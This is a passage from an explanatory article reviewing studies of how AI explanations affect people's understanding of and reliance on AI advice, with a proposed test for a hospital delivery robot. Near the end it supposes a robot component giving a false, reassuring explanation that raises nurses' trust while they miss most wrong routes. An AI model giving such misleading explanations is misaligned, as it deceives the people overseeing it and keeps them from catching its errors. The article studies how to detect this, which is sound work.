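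Asking people to predict the system's answer is the weakest test because it makes them think about the system, which a busy nurse may not do. When Buçinca and her co-authors used this test instead of asking people for their own answers, people's preference switched to the photographs. Accuracy on the real task is closer to what a hospital cares about, but people can improve it just by following a reliable system more often. The strongest test therefore scores people separately on the system's right and wrong advice.

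A high score means little without a comparison group. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) points out that people in an earlier study scored about 81% with explanations, but nobody took the test without them. Its own experiment included a group with no explanations and compared two ways of describing what would change a decision. For the robot, a single value would be "I would take the main corridor if the wait were 1 minute", and a range would be "I would take it for any wait under 2 minutes". Ranges significantly improved people's understanding of the model compared with no explanation, while single values did not. However, the type of explanation made no significant difference to how well people could mimic the model's behaviour.

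### Predicting a language model's answers

Language models can use another model's explanations to predict its answers, but that doesn't show people can. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested how well both people and models make these predictions on yes-or-no questions that require some reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop.

In the first phase of the test, a person or model saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a slightly different follow-up question, then predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. The follow-ups came from seven methods, such as changing "all" to "some" or adding a relevant fact.

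Two language models served as judges and also predicted the answers of two other models. Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15. Because they could decline to guess, part of the gain may come from the judges guessing more often.

The 28 human participants improved much less, from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but the rise in confidence is much clearer than the gain in accuracy. No comparison group took a second look without an explanation, so even the small gain may not be due to the explanations.

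The participants' written comments suggest that people did well when the explanation gave a criterion they could apply to the follow-up, and that in other cases a persuasive detail misled them. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this case to illustrate how people can abandon a correct prediction after reading an explanation.

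The model judges were also poor substitutes for people. On the questions that people answered, the judges' predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, with or without explanations.

### Learning to do the task

A stricter test is whether people do a task better on their own after reading an explanation. The comparison group has to learn from the same examples without the explanation, because practice alone also helps.

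Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, taught people to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best strategy is to choose the test that comes closest to splitting the possible faults in half. With eight possible faults, an even split always leaves four, while a one-seven split may leave seven.

The researchers had a program learn this strategy from examples and used several language models to turn it into explanations. Three language models, two of which had helped write the explanations, judged them better than a single model's. In two other subjects, the three models also judged such explanations better than hand-written templates that had helped people learn in earlier studies.

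In the human trial, 40 people practised without explanations, 62 received the language models' explanations, and 42 received short ones written by experts. Everyone saw feedback on their practice answers. They then worked on 15 problems about circuits, blocked water pipes and searching an ordered list, choosing which test to run first in each. The same strategy works well in all three kinds of problem. The researchers scored each choice by how much information the test would provide.

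In the pre-registered analysis, the groups did not differ significantly on any of the three subjects. Neither the highly rated explanations nor the experts' explanations did significantly better than learning alone.

In an exploratory analysis of the 56 people who had done best on their first problem, those given expert explanations scored about one standard deviation higher on circuits than those given language models' explanations or those who learned alone. The language models' explanations still gave no advantage over learning alone. The researchers also divided people by reading time and the pipe problems by difficulty, and found further advantages for the expert explanations. With so many ways to divide a small sample, some differences will appear by chance, so these findings need to be tested in a new trial.

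Ai and colleagues suspect that the language models' explanations were too long and complex for the task. The judges were told to consider depth and level of detail, which would favour longer explanations whether or not people learned more from them.

### Liking, understanding and deciding well

People may like an explanation and understand it without making better decisions. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) measured both liking and understanding. GPT-4 turned the SHAP scores behind a credit assessment into a short story about the applicant. In one survey, 68 people without data science training answered questions using the stories and using plots of the raw scores.

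Between 72% and 85% of participants preferred the stories, depending on whether the question was about ease, confidence, speed or likelihood of use. The figure for speed was 72%, although participants took about 11% longer to answer with the stories, a difference that was not statistically significant.

| What people had to do | With stories | With SHAP plots |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best summary of the reasons for the assessment | 83.8% correct | 33.8% correct |
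| Say how a change in two features would affect the decision | 64.7% correct | 48.5% correct |
| Choose the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% correct | 61.7% correct |
| Make their own credit decision | 44.1% agreed with the model | 44.1% agreed with the model |

The stories significantly improved understanding on the first two questions. GPT-4 had instructions to end each story with a summary, which probably helped people choose a summary. The last row measures agreement with the model, which may have been wrong, so it doesn't show whether anyone decided well.

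A story can be easy to understand and still contain errors. One of the paper's examples describes a loan applicant as living in his own house, when the data lists him as renting. Five of the data scientists in another survey complained that the stories went beyond the facts.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe et al., 2026) reports an experiment on whether LLM-written explanations improve people's decisions. The 320 participants judged either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 67% to 76% of the time. One group saw only the prediction, while the others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

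Explanations did not significantly affect accuracy. They made people follow the predictions more often, although only the neutral style differed significantly from showing the prediction alone. People were also no better at knowing when they were right.

Much of the increase in how often people followed the model came from cases in which it was wrong. This exploratory finding may explain why the increase didn't help, even though the model was fairly accurate. The share of people who beat the model was 30% with the prediction alone, 31% with neutral explanations and 23% to 24% with the two persuasive styles, but these differences were not significant.

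*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave people information in stages and found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. Their accuracy rose substantially, to 49.8%, when they saw the AI system's answer. It did not improve further when they saw the system's explanation, though their confidence had risen. The researchers had told them that the system was right about 76% of the time, so many people were rejecting good advice.

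### When explanations make people accept wrong advice

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. An explanation can reduce one while increasing the other, which average accuracy does not show.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people assess used-car prices with advice that was right 75% of the time. The AI system based its advice on photographs and technical specifications. Some people saw only its overall advice. Others also saw a separate assessment from each source, an explanation in words, or both. With this mix of right and wrong advice,

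$$\text{accuracy}=0.75\times\text{right advice followed}+0.25\times\text{wrong advice overruled}$$

| | Overall advice only | Separate assessments and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong advice overruled | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Correct decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |

Accuracy went up even though people caught fewer of the system's errors, because the advice was right three times as often as it was wrong. Anyone who always followed the system would have scored 75%, better than either group's average. A hospital that looked only at the bottom row would conclude that the extra information had helped its staff judge the advice.

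Averaged over people with and without the separate assessments, explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they overruled was 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them, not a significant difference. The separate assessments did more harm. When both sources agreed, showing people this cut the share of wrong advice they overruled from 37.5% to 25.0%. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was equally reliable whether or not the sources agreed, but people treated agreement as confirmation.

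Advice can have this effect without any explanation. In five experiments, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that access to AI advice almost stopped people from admitting that they didn't know an answer. The advice was usually wrong, and people gave incorrect answers more often and with greater confidence.

Some designs have reduced over-reliance. One, which researchers call cognitive forcing, makes people decide before they see the advice, though this takes extra effort. Buçinca and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which people performed best this way. In a 2025 trial by Bo and colleagues, summarised by Marusich and colleagues, a permanent disclaimer tended to help people rely on a language model appropriately. Other measures reduced over-reliance but slowed people down.

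An AI system can also express doubt or show its evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, cite work in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced over-reliance. They also cite a study in which lists of sources were associated with lower over-reliance, although people opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time. In their own experiment, 208 people decided whether to use an AI system's verdict on a factual claim or do more research, and could open the documents behind the verdict with a click. People used the documents less when they also had a written explanation. They overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether or not the system was right, but this is weaker evidence than a fall in the number of wrong verdicts they accepted.

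*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research suggesting that explanations prevent blind acceptance only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. "The main door is locked" meets this condition if the nurse can see the door, but "This is the best route" doesn't, because she would have to plan the journey herself to check it.

### A test plan for the robot

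The hospital should first decide what nurses need to do with the explanation. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) provides a starting point, a list of 60 things that people do with information about an AI system, such as calling a pharmacist or asking for more information. The list is based on interviews with nine doctors and five teachers. Here, a nurse should be able to predict the robot's route and send it the other way when it is wrong.

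The test could then run as follows:

1. Randomly assign 80 nurses to two equal groups and show everyone today's detour. One group reads, "The main door is locked and the wait is 5 minutes, so this way is 3 minutes faster. I always take the quickest route." The other reads only, "I am taking the service corridor."
2. Give both groups the facts of ten new journeys and ask which way the robot will go. Don't tell them the answers.
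3. Show them twelve more journeys with the robot's chosen route, which is right in eight cases and wrong in four. The explanation group also reads the robot's reason each time. Each nurse either lets the robot go or sends it the other way.
4. Ask for ratings of trust and understanding at the end.

The ten journeys should distinguish a nurse who has understood the robot from one who has learned a rule of thumb. In the table below, crowds don't slow the robot, and its planner ignores them.

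| Journey | Wait at main door (minutes) | Main corridor crowded? | Delay in service corridor (minutes) | Total times, main and service | Robot's route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | No | 0 | 4 and 6 | Main |
| 2 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 4 and 6 | Main |
| 3 | 1 | No | 0 | 5 and 6 | Main |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | 0 | 5 and 6 | Main |
| 5 | 3 | No | 0 | 7 and 6 | Service |
| 6 | 4 | No | 0 | 8 and 6 | Service |
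| 7 | 6 | No | 0 | 10 and 6 | Service |
| 8 | 5 | No | 4 | 9 and 10 | Main |
| 9 | 8 | Yes | 4 | 12 and 10 | Service |
| 10 | 8 | No | 4 | 12 and 10 | Service |

The nurses see the waits, crowds and delays, but not the last two columns. A nurse who knows that the robot compares total times can get all ten right. One who thinks it avoids locked doors gets seven, and one who gives the same answer every time gets five.

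The four journeys with wrong routes need the same care. In these, the robot takes the service corridor because its map still shows a locked door that someone has opened. A light on the ward shows the nurse that the door is open. The light also shows an open door in some of the eight right journeys, but there the robot takes the service corridor because a parked bed, which the nurse can't see, would delay it by 4 minutes in the main corridor. Without an explanation, she can't tell these situations apart. If the robot tells her that the door is locked, she can look at the light and send it the other way.

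With four wrong routes per nurse, each group makes 160 judgements. Even if these were all independent, a difference of less than about 11 percentage points between the groups could be due to chance.

### How a false explanation would score

Suppose the hospital adds a third group of 40 nurses, who get their explanations from the component trained on porters' remarks. Whenever the robot takes the service corridor, this component gives the explanation, "The main corridor is crowded, so I am taking a quieter way." The explanation sounds considerate but is false. The numbers below are invented to show a pattern the test could reveal.

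| Invented results | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Routes predicted, out of 10 | 5.4 | 8.7 | 4.5 |
| Right routes accepted | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Wrong routes overruled | 40% | 75% | 15% |
| All decisions correct | 67% | 85% | 68% |

The false explanation scores highest on trust and on accepting right routes. It even leads to slightly more correct decisions overall than no explanation, because the robot is right twice as often as it is wrong. But the nurses who get it miss 85% of the wrong routes. They can't see the main corridor from the ward, so they can't check whether it is crowded, and the explanation gives them no reason to look at the door light. A nurse who believes that the robot avoids crowds also predicts only four of the ten journeys correctly.

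Real experiments suggest that false explanations do harm, but don't show how. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reviews studies in which incorrect explanations made people less accurate, in one case even when they later did the task without the system. It notes that these studies measured accuracy, not understanding, so people may have changed how much they trusted or relied on the system without misunderstanding it. The ten predictions would help separate these effects, because a nurse who merely distrusts the robot can still predict which way it will go.
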